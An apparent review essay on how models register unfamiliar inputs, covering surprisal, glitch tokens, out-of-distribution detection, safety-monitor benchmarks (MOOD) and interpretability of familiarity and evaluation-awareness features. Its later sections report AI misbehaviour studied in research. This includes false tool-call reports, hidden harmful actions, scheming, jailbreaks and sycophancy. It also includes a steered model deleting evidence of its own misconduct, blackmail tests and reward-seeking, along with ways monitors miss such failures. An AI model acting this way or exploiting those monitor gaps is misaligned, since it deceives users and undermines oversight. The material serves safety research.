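In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) instead measure how much a new word shifts the probabilities of different sentence structures, ignoring which word it is. The last words of "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have very different surprisals but shift those probabilities by similar amounts. Their measure fits reading times on garden-path sentences better than surprisal does, which suggests that a sentence's structure can surprise people separately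 from its words.

Sentence structure also limits the n-gram explanation. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) placed zero, four or nine words between a subject and its verb. N-gram surprisal did not improve predictions of reading times at the verb, and larger neural models fitted them no better than smaller ones. Michaelov and Levy intended their explanation only for ordinary text, where such sentences are less common.

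### Can reading times refute surprisal theory?

Yoshida and colleagues point out a problem with their own result: if researchers may train a model until its surprisal matches the reading times, no reading times could count against the theory. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, gives a mathematical version of this objection. For any measure of effort d, one can define a language model with probabilities

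q(w) = exp(−d(w)) / Σ exp(−d(w′))

where the sum covers every word w′ that could come next. Suppose there are three such words, with efforts of 1, 2 and 3. The formula gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With natural logarithms, their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which rise by exactly 1 each time, just as the efforts do.

Cotterell argues that researchers used to avoid this problem by assuming that the model that best predicted human writing was the right one. That assumption can be tested, and results from larger models suggest that it is wrong. The remedy would be to choose the model on independent grounds, such as known limits of human memory, before looking at any reading times.

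Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, argue that surprisal is only a measurement, which different models arrive at in different ways. They compared three small models with people's guesses about how 3,085 sentences would end. GPT-2's probabilities had a 0.92 correlation with those of one Pythia model, but no model's correlation with the human guesses exceeded 0.452. Agreement was weaker on unlikely endings, partly because few people had guessed them. Image networks likewise shared far more mistakes with one another than with people.

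These objections concern the theory that surprisal explains how people read. The evidence that models and people respond differently to rare names and garden-path sentences doesn't depend on that theory being true.

### Tokens a model has hardly seen

The opposite case is text that people can read easily but that is very rare in a model's training data. Before training, developers use a separate program, the tokenizer, to fix the vocabulary of tokens, the units in which the model reads text. They often build this vocabulary from a different and smaller set of texts. In an extreme case, a username might appear thousands of times in those texts and get its own token, but hardly ever appear in the training data. The model then learns almost nothing about that token, while a person would see only an odd name and could copy it letter by letter.

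*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how such "glitch tokens" can make a model produce false or garbled output, and warns that attackers could use them to get around safeguards. It presents automatic methods for finding them in models with public weights. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, tend to cluster together. A search based on this clustering found, on average, 63.20% of the glitch tokens across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters.

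Glitch tokens are rare in training by definition, and the clustering suggests that some also stand out inside the model. Surprisal is less suited to finding the cause of the garbled output, because it measures how well the model predicted a token, while the garbling comes from how the model processes the token once it is in the input. Developers can test every token in a vocabulary, but not every unusual sentence or task.

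### Common and rare versions of the same task

A task can also be rare even when every word in it is common. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, turns "cat" into "png", and rot-2 turns it into "ecv". Someone who had just learned the rule would probably find rot-2 easier, because it requires less counting. But rot-13 is much more common online, where people use it to hide puzzle solutions and plot spoilers.

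GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the rot-13 messages correctly and none of the messages with any other shift. GPT-4 encoded messages significantly better with rot-13 than with rot-2. But it decoded rot-1 and rot-3 better than rot-13, even though rot-13 is the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained more tutorials, which often use rot-1 and rot-3. Frequency in one collection of text is therefore only a rough guide to what is rare for a particular model.

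*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains why these ciphers make a good test. Their difficulty depends on the number of steps, which is unrelated to how common each shift is. Any text can be the hidden message, so researchers can also vary how probable the answer is. The paper found signs of real reasoning in models that write out their steps, alongside effects of memorisation and of the answer's probability.

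The reading-time and cipher results together show that a capable model can be less surprised than people by a rare fact but more disrupted by a trivial change. A large model is trained on enough text to learn that a particular uncommon surname follows a certain word. The same training can give it a well-practised procedure for shifting letters by 13 but none for shifting them by 2, while a person who understands the rule can use any number.

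The cipher scores from 2023 are a poor guide to current reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering and can often run code. A few lines of code can decode every shift equally well. Rarity is now more likely to matter when a model answers without working through the steps, or when it misses a change to a familiar rule.

Arithmetic in another base is a familiar task with a changed rule. In base 9, 27 + 15 is 43, because 7 + 5 is one nine with three left over. An answer of 42 would suggest that the model had used base 10. Many people would make the same slip, so a fair test would compare how much accuracy people and the model each lose when the rule changes.

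## Do probability and distance scores detect what is new to a model?

A language model gives a probability to every text, and a generative image model can do something similar for pictures. A simple way to try to detect inputs that are new to a classifier is therefore to train a generative model on the same data and reject any input it gives a low probability. Researchers had proposed this by 1994, and many expected generative models to avoid the false confidence that classifiers show on strange inputs.

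### House numbers that outscore the training pictures

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) with Glow, a network that computes the exact probability density of a picture. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a small region can have a high density but contain very little probability. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers.

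Density here is measured in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. Every extra bit halves the density, so Glow assigned the house numbers a vastly higher density than new photographs of the kind it was trained on.

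Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not help. The failure occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to how much the colour values vary. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. To see why this matters, suppose the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the foreign data follow one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the training data has

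log p(x) = constant − x²/8

The average of x² is 4 for the training data and 1 for the foreign data, so the last term averages −0.5 for the training data and −0.125 for the foreign data. The foreign data get the higher average log density even though the model is exactly right.

The derivation is approximate and covers only a simplified version of Glow, but other results agree with it. Making pictures greyer raised their density, and pictures of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits.

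### Dense regions with almost no samples

After training on CIFAR-10, Glow assigns high probability density to pictures of house numbers, but none of the pictures it generates look like house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a property of high-dimensional spaces.

In a standard Gaussian with 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 10,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so its distance is about √10,000, or 100. Almost every sample lies between 98 and 102 from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where it is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the density at distance 100, but the region near the origin has so little volume that samples practically never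 land there.

The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. Inside it, −log p is close to its average value, the entropy H. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flag a batch of M inputs if its density is either too low or too high:

| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

They estimate H from the training pictures and choose ε so that about 99% of batches of familiar pictures pass. In the Gaussian example, −log p at the origin is 5,000 below H, so this test flags the origin, which a test for low density alone would rate as the most ordinary point.

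With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. This is much better than plain likelihood, but many systems have to judge inputs one at a time. The test was also less effective on collections more similar to the training data. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs with different labels, even when each batch had 150 pictures.

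In some cases, the densities that a model assigned to familiar and foreign pictures overlapped almost completely. With one model trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters, though it mistakenly flagged 5% of clothing batches. With another kind of model trained on the same clothing pictures, it flagged 99% of batches of two letter pictures. Whether the letters counted as unusual therefore depended on the model as well as the data.

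A more basic limit is that the test reduces each input to a single number. In the Gaussian example, the point (100, 0, 0, …, 0) passes because it is exactly 100 from the origin, but no sample would ever have one coordinate of 100 and 9,999 coordinates of 0.

### Why a better density model may not help

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model's density scores could not reliably identify unusual inputs, because density depends on how someone chooses to describe the data. Suppose a picture's brightness x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 everywhere in that range. If an engineer records z = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√z). A picture with brightness x = 0.1 now has a density of 5, and one with x = 0.9 has a density of 0.56, a ninefold difference between two pictures that have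 not changed.

Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, data can always be described in a way that makes the density the same everywhere. Under that description, neither low density nor typicality can flag anything. Nobody would use it in practice, but if detection works with pixel values, it works partly because pixel values were chosen, even though they may be a sensible choice for many purposes.

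Researchers still disagree about why the original models failed. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) disputes the typical-set account and attributes the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that a likelihood test can fail even when the model is not badly calibrated.

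Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also argue that dense regions can hold little probability, but they say this happens because simple pictures vary in only a few directions. If the density around simple pictures is a million times higher than elsewhere but the region they occupy is a billion times smaller, that region holds only a thousandth as much probability. Their detector combines likelihood with an estimate of the number of these directions, and matches or beats other methods that use the same generative models.

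*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites several works with a different explanation, which is that likelihood depends mostly on low-level features that many image collections share and very little on what the pictures show. That would also explain why pictures of house numbers pass as familiar so easily.

Li and colleagues found that improving a density model can make detection worse. They fitted bell curves, the model behind Mahalanobis distance, to an image network's activations, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance with a cruder one. Detection of foreign pictures improved steadily as the fit got worse.

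Their one-dimensional example, with training data centred on 0 and foreign data centred on 2, shows how this can happen. The best model of the training data is centred on 0, and it rates a reading of −3 as much stranger than a reading of 2. A very bad model centred far to the left rates readings as stranger the further right they are. That is the best possible rule for finding these foreign data, but it would be useless if they were on the left.

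### A benchmark of failures left out of training

The same scores might still help catch harmful behaviour by language models. Developers often run a safety classifier, also called a guard model, that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. The classifier may miss kinds of failure that were not in its training data, so a score that flags unfamiliar conversations could be a useful backup.

This is hard to test on existing classifiers because their developers have trained them on huge collections of known failures. Outside researchers cannot easily tell which failures are new to a classifier, and its next version may have been trained on any new failure that someone publishes. For *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe,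 leaving out certain known failures. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests whether monitors catch the failures that were left out.

"New" here means absent from the safety training. The classifiers started from general language models, whose original training text probably included flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in later training, so leaving a failure out at that stage is a reasonable way to simulate an unexpected one.

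MOOD has seven sets of unfamiliar failures:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user gets around a model's safety training.
- **False reports about tool calls:** the assistant claims, for example, that a failed call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant takes harmful actions without telling the user.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a concealed plan to cause harm.
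- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of telling the truth.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices.

The researchers tested four ways to detect unfamiliar conversations: perplexity, activation distance, disagreement among classifiers, and a language model's estimate of its own certainty. Perplexity and distance helped most in the results below. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the conversation. Activation distance is the Mahalanobis distance of the safety classifier's final activations from its activations for safe conversations. The researchers added one or both measures to the classifier's own score, with as much weight as possible without reducing the number of familiar harms it caught. They then set the threshold so the monitor would flag only 1% of familiar safe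 conversations.

These are the shares of unsafe conversations that the monitors caught, known as recall, for classifiers based on Gemma 2 9B, a small model with public weights:

| Test set | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tool calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
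| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both scores to the classifier raised its average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include the familiar harms. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rose from about 31% to 39%. The gain is useful but modest, since letting the classifier flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1% would have raised its average recall to 44.1% without either score.

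Feng and colleagues also report that a small model with both scores can match a classifier 20 times its size. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models, where the smallest reached 36.7% recall with both scores and the largest reached 36.0% without them, but not for Gemma 2, where the equivalent figures were 34.8% and 40.4%. Adding both scores to the largest Gemma model raised its recall by only 0.4 points, though the researchers suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

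Training on more kinds of failure is not a reliable substitute for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues trained one classifier on six of the seven unfamiliar sets and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six classifiers on one extra set each and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The single classifier caught 82% of the scheming conversations, compared with 58% for the six together, and 61% of the jailbreaks, compared with 69%. But it caught only 1.9% of the insecure code. The comparison somewhat favours the six, because together they can also raise more false alarms.

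### How averages and activations hide the odd part

Perplexity averages over a whole conversation, which dilutes a short anomaly. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, of which 495 have a surprisal of 2 bits and 5 have a surprisal of 12 bits. The average is

(495 × 2 + 5 × 12) / 500 = 2.1 bits

Without the five odd tokens, it would be 2.0. Safe conversations probably differ from one another by much more than 0.1 bits, so a threshold that passes 99% of them would pass this one too.

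In one of MOOD's conversations, a tool that should create a music playlist returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. A person who reads the error message knows that the reply is false, but few of its words are improbable, because most of it is what the assistant would have written after a successful call. In a sycophantic reply, by contrast, flattering words throughout the text raise the average improbability.

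An engineer could use the highest surprisal in a conversation instead of the average. That would avoid the dilution, but an uncommon surname in a harmless conversation might then raise an alarm.

Perplexity lowered recall on both sets of tool-call failures. Tool calls follow a rigid format, so they may be easier to predict than ordinary conversation. If so, their low perplexity would make them look safer than average. Image models similarly assign high likelihood to flat colours.

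Activation distance has a different weakness. A network can give similar activations to inputs that its training never required it to tell apart. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs and cats similar activations. Feng and colleagues looked for this problem in their largest Qwen classifier. The activations for familiar conversations fell mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Those for sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line, so the distance score added little to what the classifier already measured.

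Merging explains the results for insecure code and tool calls less fully. Their activations lay further from the line, but adding the distance score improved recall by a large factor only because recall had started near zero. For insecure code, it rose from 0.0% to 3.2%. The distance score also has to outweigh a classifier that may rate these conversations as very safe, and the researchers limited the score's weight to protect recall on familiar harms.

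Using five classifiers instead of one did not help either. The group caught 37.1% on average, slightly less than a single classifier, because the five gave nearly the same scores, as would happen if they had all learned to ignore the same differences.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

A monitor can also flag an input that is unusual by its measure but ordinary to people. To check for this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. One is a knock-knock joke, which would presumably seem as ordinary to a Swahili speaker as the original does to an English speaker.

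| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 7.6% |

The first and third rows show that the same conversations were unusual in one sense but not the other. The classifier rated them as safe, but its activations were so far from those for safe English conversations that the distance score flagged nearly all of them.

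The last row is more surprising, because 20 conversations are a tiny part of the data. The formula for Mahalanobis distance suggests how so few could make Swahili look much less remote. Suppose 20,000 English conversations vary in some direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, and every Swahili conversation is displaced by 1 in that direction. A Swahili conversation's distance from the average is then 1/0.01 = 100. Adding 20 Swahili conversations, about a thousandth of the data, raises the variance from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. The standard deviation becomes about 0.033, and the distance falls to about 30.

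Feng and colleagues see this as good news, because developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked them. Average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. But someone first has to notice that the flagged conversations are harmless, and similar false alarms could occur with other unfamiliar languages and formats. The added examples also make Swahili as a whole look less unusual, so the monitor might become worse at catching harmful conversations in that language. MOOD cannot test this because it has no unsafe conversations in Swahili.

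### Rangoli, roads and sleeping cats

Image networks show a similar mismatch between the differences people notice and those that change activations. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, examined two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2. They averaged the final activations for 100 pictures of a concept and scaled the result to add up to 1, which gave a typical pattern Q. They scaled each test picture's activations in the same way to get P, and measured the difference with the KL divergence:

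D = Σₖ Pₖ log(Pₖ / Qₖ)

For example, suppose a network has three units and the typical pattern is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A picture with the pattern (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a divergence of about 0.03, and one with the pattern (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) has a divergence of about 1.17.

Pictures of cats, dogs and cars produced activations close to the typical pattern for their concept. Microscope images and rangoli (decorative floor patterns from South Asia), which have no ImageNet label, produced much less consistent activations. The networks gave the most common label to only 12% to 22% of the pictures of each of these two concepts, but gave some kind of cat label to over 75% of cat pictures.

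Inconsistent activations are different from distant ones, and unfamiliarity is not their only possible cause. Rangoli designs vary widely, so their activations might also vary a lot in a network that had trained on them. The experiment did not test this explanation by including a familiar concept with equally varied pictures.

Ponde and colleagues also compared pictures within a single concept. Road scenes from Turkey were consistently further from the typical pattern for Indian roads than new Indian scenes were. However, standing cats were no further from the pattern for sleeping cats than other sleeping cats were. People can easily see whether a cat is asleep, but the networks could label it a cat without that information. The road pictures came from two separate collections, so the cameras or the choice of scenes could explain some of the difference between the Turkish and Indian roads.

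They then ran a related test on two language models, using averaged activations. Sentences about computer science were clearly separate from lines of Shakespeare, with distances between the two groups at least 1.4 times those within them. Tweets labelled as hateful were barely separate from those labelled as not hateful, with a ratio of 1.01. The labels may be part of the reason, because people often disagree about which tweets are hateful. The models may still contain the information needed to tell the tweets apart, because a trained classifier can use small differences that hardly affect an overall distance.

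### Distance from a chosen reference set

Li and colleagues measured how much information an overall distance misses. They trained a simple classifier on the activations for both familiar and foreign pictures, and it separated the two groups better than any of the standard scores. An ordinary detector cannot be trained this way because it has no foreign pictures to learn from.

Much of the difference came from directions in the activations that were irrelevant to the comparison. When the researchers computed Mahalanobis distance using only the most useful directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with one foreign collection made the score worse at detecting others. Larger models reduced the problem, but even with a very large network trained on pictures from across the internet, the specially trained classifier had an error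 of over 5% on the hardest collection.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which foreign data matter. Every working detector makes such an assumption, often just by using a particular layer or set of ordinary examples.

A probability or distance score measures how far an input is from a chosen reference set, not the input's novelty as such, so the score can change while the model stays the same. A Swahili joke may be ordinary compared with all the text a language model learned from, far from its English safety data, and fairly close to that data once it includes 20 Swahili conversations.

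## Can interpretability read a model's own sense of what is strange?

A distance score can flag a Swahili joke as unusual, but it doesn't show that the model uses the difference. Saying that the model represents strangeness is a stronger claim. It means that the model encodes an input's oddness in activations that later computation can use. Researchers can look for such a signal with interpretability, the study of what a network's activations represent.

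Anyone who searches thousands of internal features will find some that are more active on odd inputs than on ordinary ones, so a candidate should have to pass several tests:

1. It is active on inputs that are new to the model, including ones that played no part in finding it.
2. It stays quiet on inputs that merely contain rare words or an uncommon topic.
3. Strengthening or weakening it changes what the model does.
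4. People can rate the same inputs, so researchers can see where people and the model disagree.

If altering a signal changes nothing, the signal may still work as a detector, but there is no evidence that the model relies on it.

### Names a model knows

The clearest evidence concerns names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They excluded the rest.

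They then used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations x as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is a feature, a is how active the feature is (usually zero), and b is a constant. For every feature, they recorded how often it was active on the last token of a name:

separation = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

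A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Ferrando and colleagues calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four, so it had to work for all of them. They found a feature for known names by reversing the subtraction.

In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The number 20 is common, so the unknown-name feature seems to respond to the unfamiliar title as a whole.

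To test the features on new inputs, the researchers used 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

| Model | Unknown-name feature active | Known-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The features respond in the right direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-name feature misses almost half of the new songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, for example because an older song has the same name.

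The features could also reflect how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous title is easy to guess. To check this, Ferrando and colleagues correlated each feature's activity on web text with the probability the model assigned to the token. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.067, which they call negligible.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature that is rarely active can hardly correlate strongly with anything. Suppose a feature is active on 0.5% of tokens, and those tokens are on average a full standard deviation less probable than the rest. The correlation would still be only

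−1 × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ −0.07

By the same arithmetic, the 0.067 for Gemma 2 2B's known-name feature could mean that it is active on tokens almost one standard deviation easier to predict than average. The unknown-name feature does better on this test, since its correlation in the same model is almost zero. Rarity in training is harder to rule out, because the names a model has little information about are usually those that rarely appeared in its training data.

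### Making a model decline or invent

The features do affect behaviour. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations:

new x = x + αd

When Ferrando and colleagues did this with the unknown-name feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also decline a question about a famous basketball player. After the feature's direction was removed from the model's weights, the model refused much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature instead led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

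The additions were large, about twice the size of the activations themselves, so the results are better evidence of what the feature can do than of how much it normally does. The effects were weaker in the other models, and in Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the known-name feature did not reduce refusals.

Part of the effect seems to come through attention, the mechanism by which a model copies information from earlier tokens. Some parts of the model retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and they attend to it less when the name is unknown. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names.

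When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. Reading the feature could therefore reveal unfamiliarity that a direct question would miss.

The study did not collect human ratings, but researchers could easily add them by asking people which names they have heard of. People's answers would probably differ most from the model's for minor towns and obscure players, which may appear in the model's training data but are unfamiliar to most people.

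### Unfamiliar by default

A model might need to detect only familiar names and treat the rest as unfamiliar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and makes the model say it has too little information to answer. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities switches the circuit off and Claude answers. The circuit stays on for Michael Batkin, an unknown person, so Claude declines.

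On this account, unfamiliarity is the absence of a familiarity signal. A misspelt name, an invented one and a real but obscure one could all get the same response, and the model would not need to represent any of them as strange.

The circuit can also misfire when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The familiarity feature then switches off the default refusal, and Claude makes up a plausible answer. For example, when someone asked it for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Weakening the familiarity features enough made it decline to answer.

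Anthropic also caused the error on purpose. When it switched on the "known answer" features, Claude said quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. In the reverse experiment, strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The account is therefore incomplete, as expected from a method that captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts.

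### What grew during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training

Safety researchers are more concerned with whether a model recognizes that it is being tested than with whether it recognizes a name. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. In 2025, Anthropic looked for it inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, using staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one scenario, company emails reveal the model's own misconduct, and a maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the evidence unnoticed.

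The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and ranked features by how much more active they were in the final model than at an early stage of its later training. Several of the features that grew most on the staged scenarios had to do with fakery:

- "Fake or suspicious content" is active on false statements and made-up terms, and makes words such as "fraud" more likely.
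- "Machine-generated text" is active on boilerplate and nonsense.
- "Rationalism and AI safety" is active on discussions of AI safety and on text about the Rationalist movement and related websites such as LessWrong.

On one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the growth there could not have come from the model reading its own written suspicions. The features changed very little on ordinary documents of the kind used in the first stage of training.

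The third feature suggests that the model was recognising a familiar genre. LessWrong has many discussions of AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model trained on them could recognise another such story. Anthropic also says that one set of scenarios closely resembled some it had used in training. So these inputs were not rare in training, even though the model may have represented them as fake. They are a real example like the hypothetical satirical news story, which a model could encode as made up even though it was common in training.

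In the test of new inputs, a staged scenario in a style the model has never encountered might not activate any of the three features, while a genuine email written like a LessWrong story might activate them. The audit did not check how the features respond to situations that are odd but real.

### Turning suspicion down

Anthropic then inhibited these features by steering in the opposite direction. It did the same with other directions related to fiction, simulation and testing. Some came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's gives a direction that represents the difference between them.

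| Scenarios | Voiced suspicion without steering | Misbehaved without steering | Misbehaved with the most effective inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Inhibiting each direction the researchers tested made the model voice suspicion less often on the synthetic scenarios, but most of these inhibitions raised misbehaviour by only 1 to 5 points or not at all. Inhibiting ten randomly chosen features just as strongly produced no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the increases in misbehaviour did not come simply from disturbing the model.

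It is weaker evidence that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. The directions might also represent something about ethical behaviour, though Anthropic considers this less likely. Inhibiting them might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the steered model deleted them without discussing the decision, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. Even if suspicion was the cause, it may only have reminded the model of its principles. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the synthetic scenarios without steering, so much of the newer model's good behaviour persisted under inhibition.

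Anthropic also tested the features without steering. It ran each of the 100 prompts ten times on an earlier version of the model that voiced suspicion less often. Among responses with no stated suspicion, the features predicted good or bad behaviour only slightly better than chance.

People could easily rate how staged these scenarios seem. The ratings would be especially useful for scenarios that activate the features but seem natural to people, because whoever wrote them would otherwise have no reason to suspect a problem.

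### Turning activations into sentences

Someone has to work out what a feature responds to before it can be read, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an NLA from two modified copies of the model they were studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single token and writes a short description of them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the activations.

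Nobody knows the right description of an activation, so training rewards any description that leads to a good reconstruction. If h stands for the original activations and ĥ for the reconstructed ones, the aim is to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

Both copies first learn from summaries of texts written by another Claude model, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The reconstructor then learns to predict activations from descriptions, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

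FVE = 1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses an NLA to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not voice. It reports signs of this awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and in 16% of responses to a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The figure for real conversations was under 1%.

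These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any one of them mentioned a test. If each description had an independent chance q of doing so, the share of responses counted as aware would be

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A share of 26% then requires a q of only about 0.6%, or one description in 166. Descriptions of nearby tokens are not independent, so the true figure could differ, but 26% does not mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful only for comparisons.

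The measure behaved as expected when used for comparison. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised it on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Making prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. However, on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than it appeared openly in the model's output, probably because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage that mentioned it.

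The measure has the same trouble with novelty as the Sonnet 4.5 features. Some descriptions of SWE-bench problems mentioned the benchmark by name, so the model had recognised a familiar test. The measure also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were ordinary conversations about designing evaluations.

Most of the evidence that the descriptions matter to behaviour comes from other tasks. In one, Claude Opus 4.6's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers took descriptions of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. Adding this direction at a single token made odd numbers much more common. This suggests the descriptions had captured something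 the model was using, though the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version.

### Details that were never there

NLAs often get details wrong. For a poem about a rabbit, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. For a passage on Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage did not mention. These false claims stayed about equally common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

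Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific claims, and that claims were more reliable when they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to tell whether an individual claim was true.

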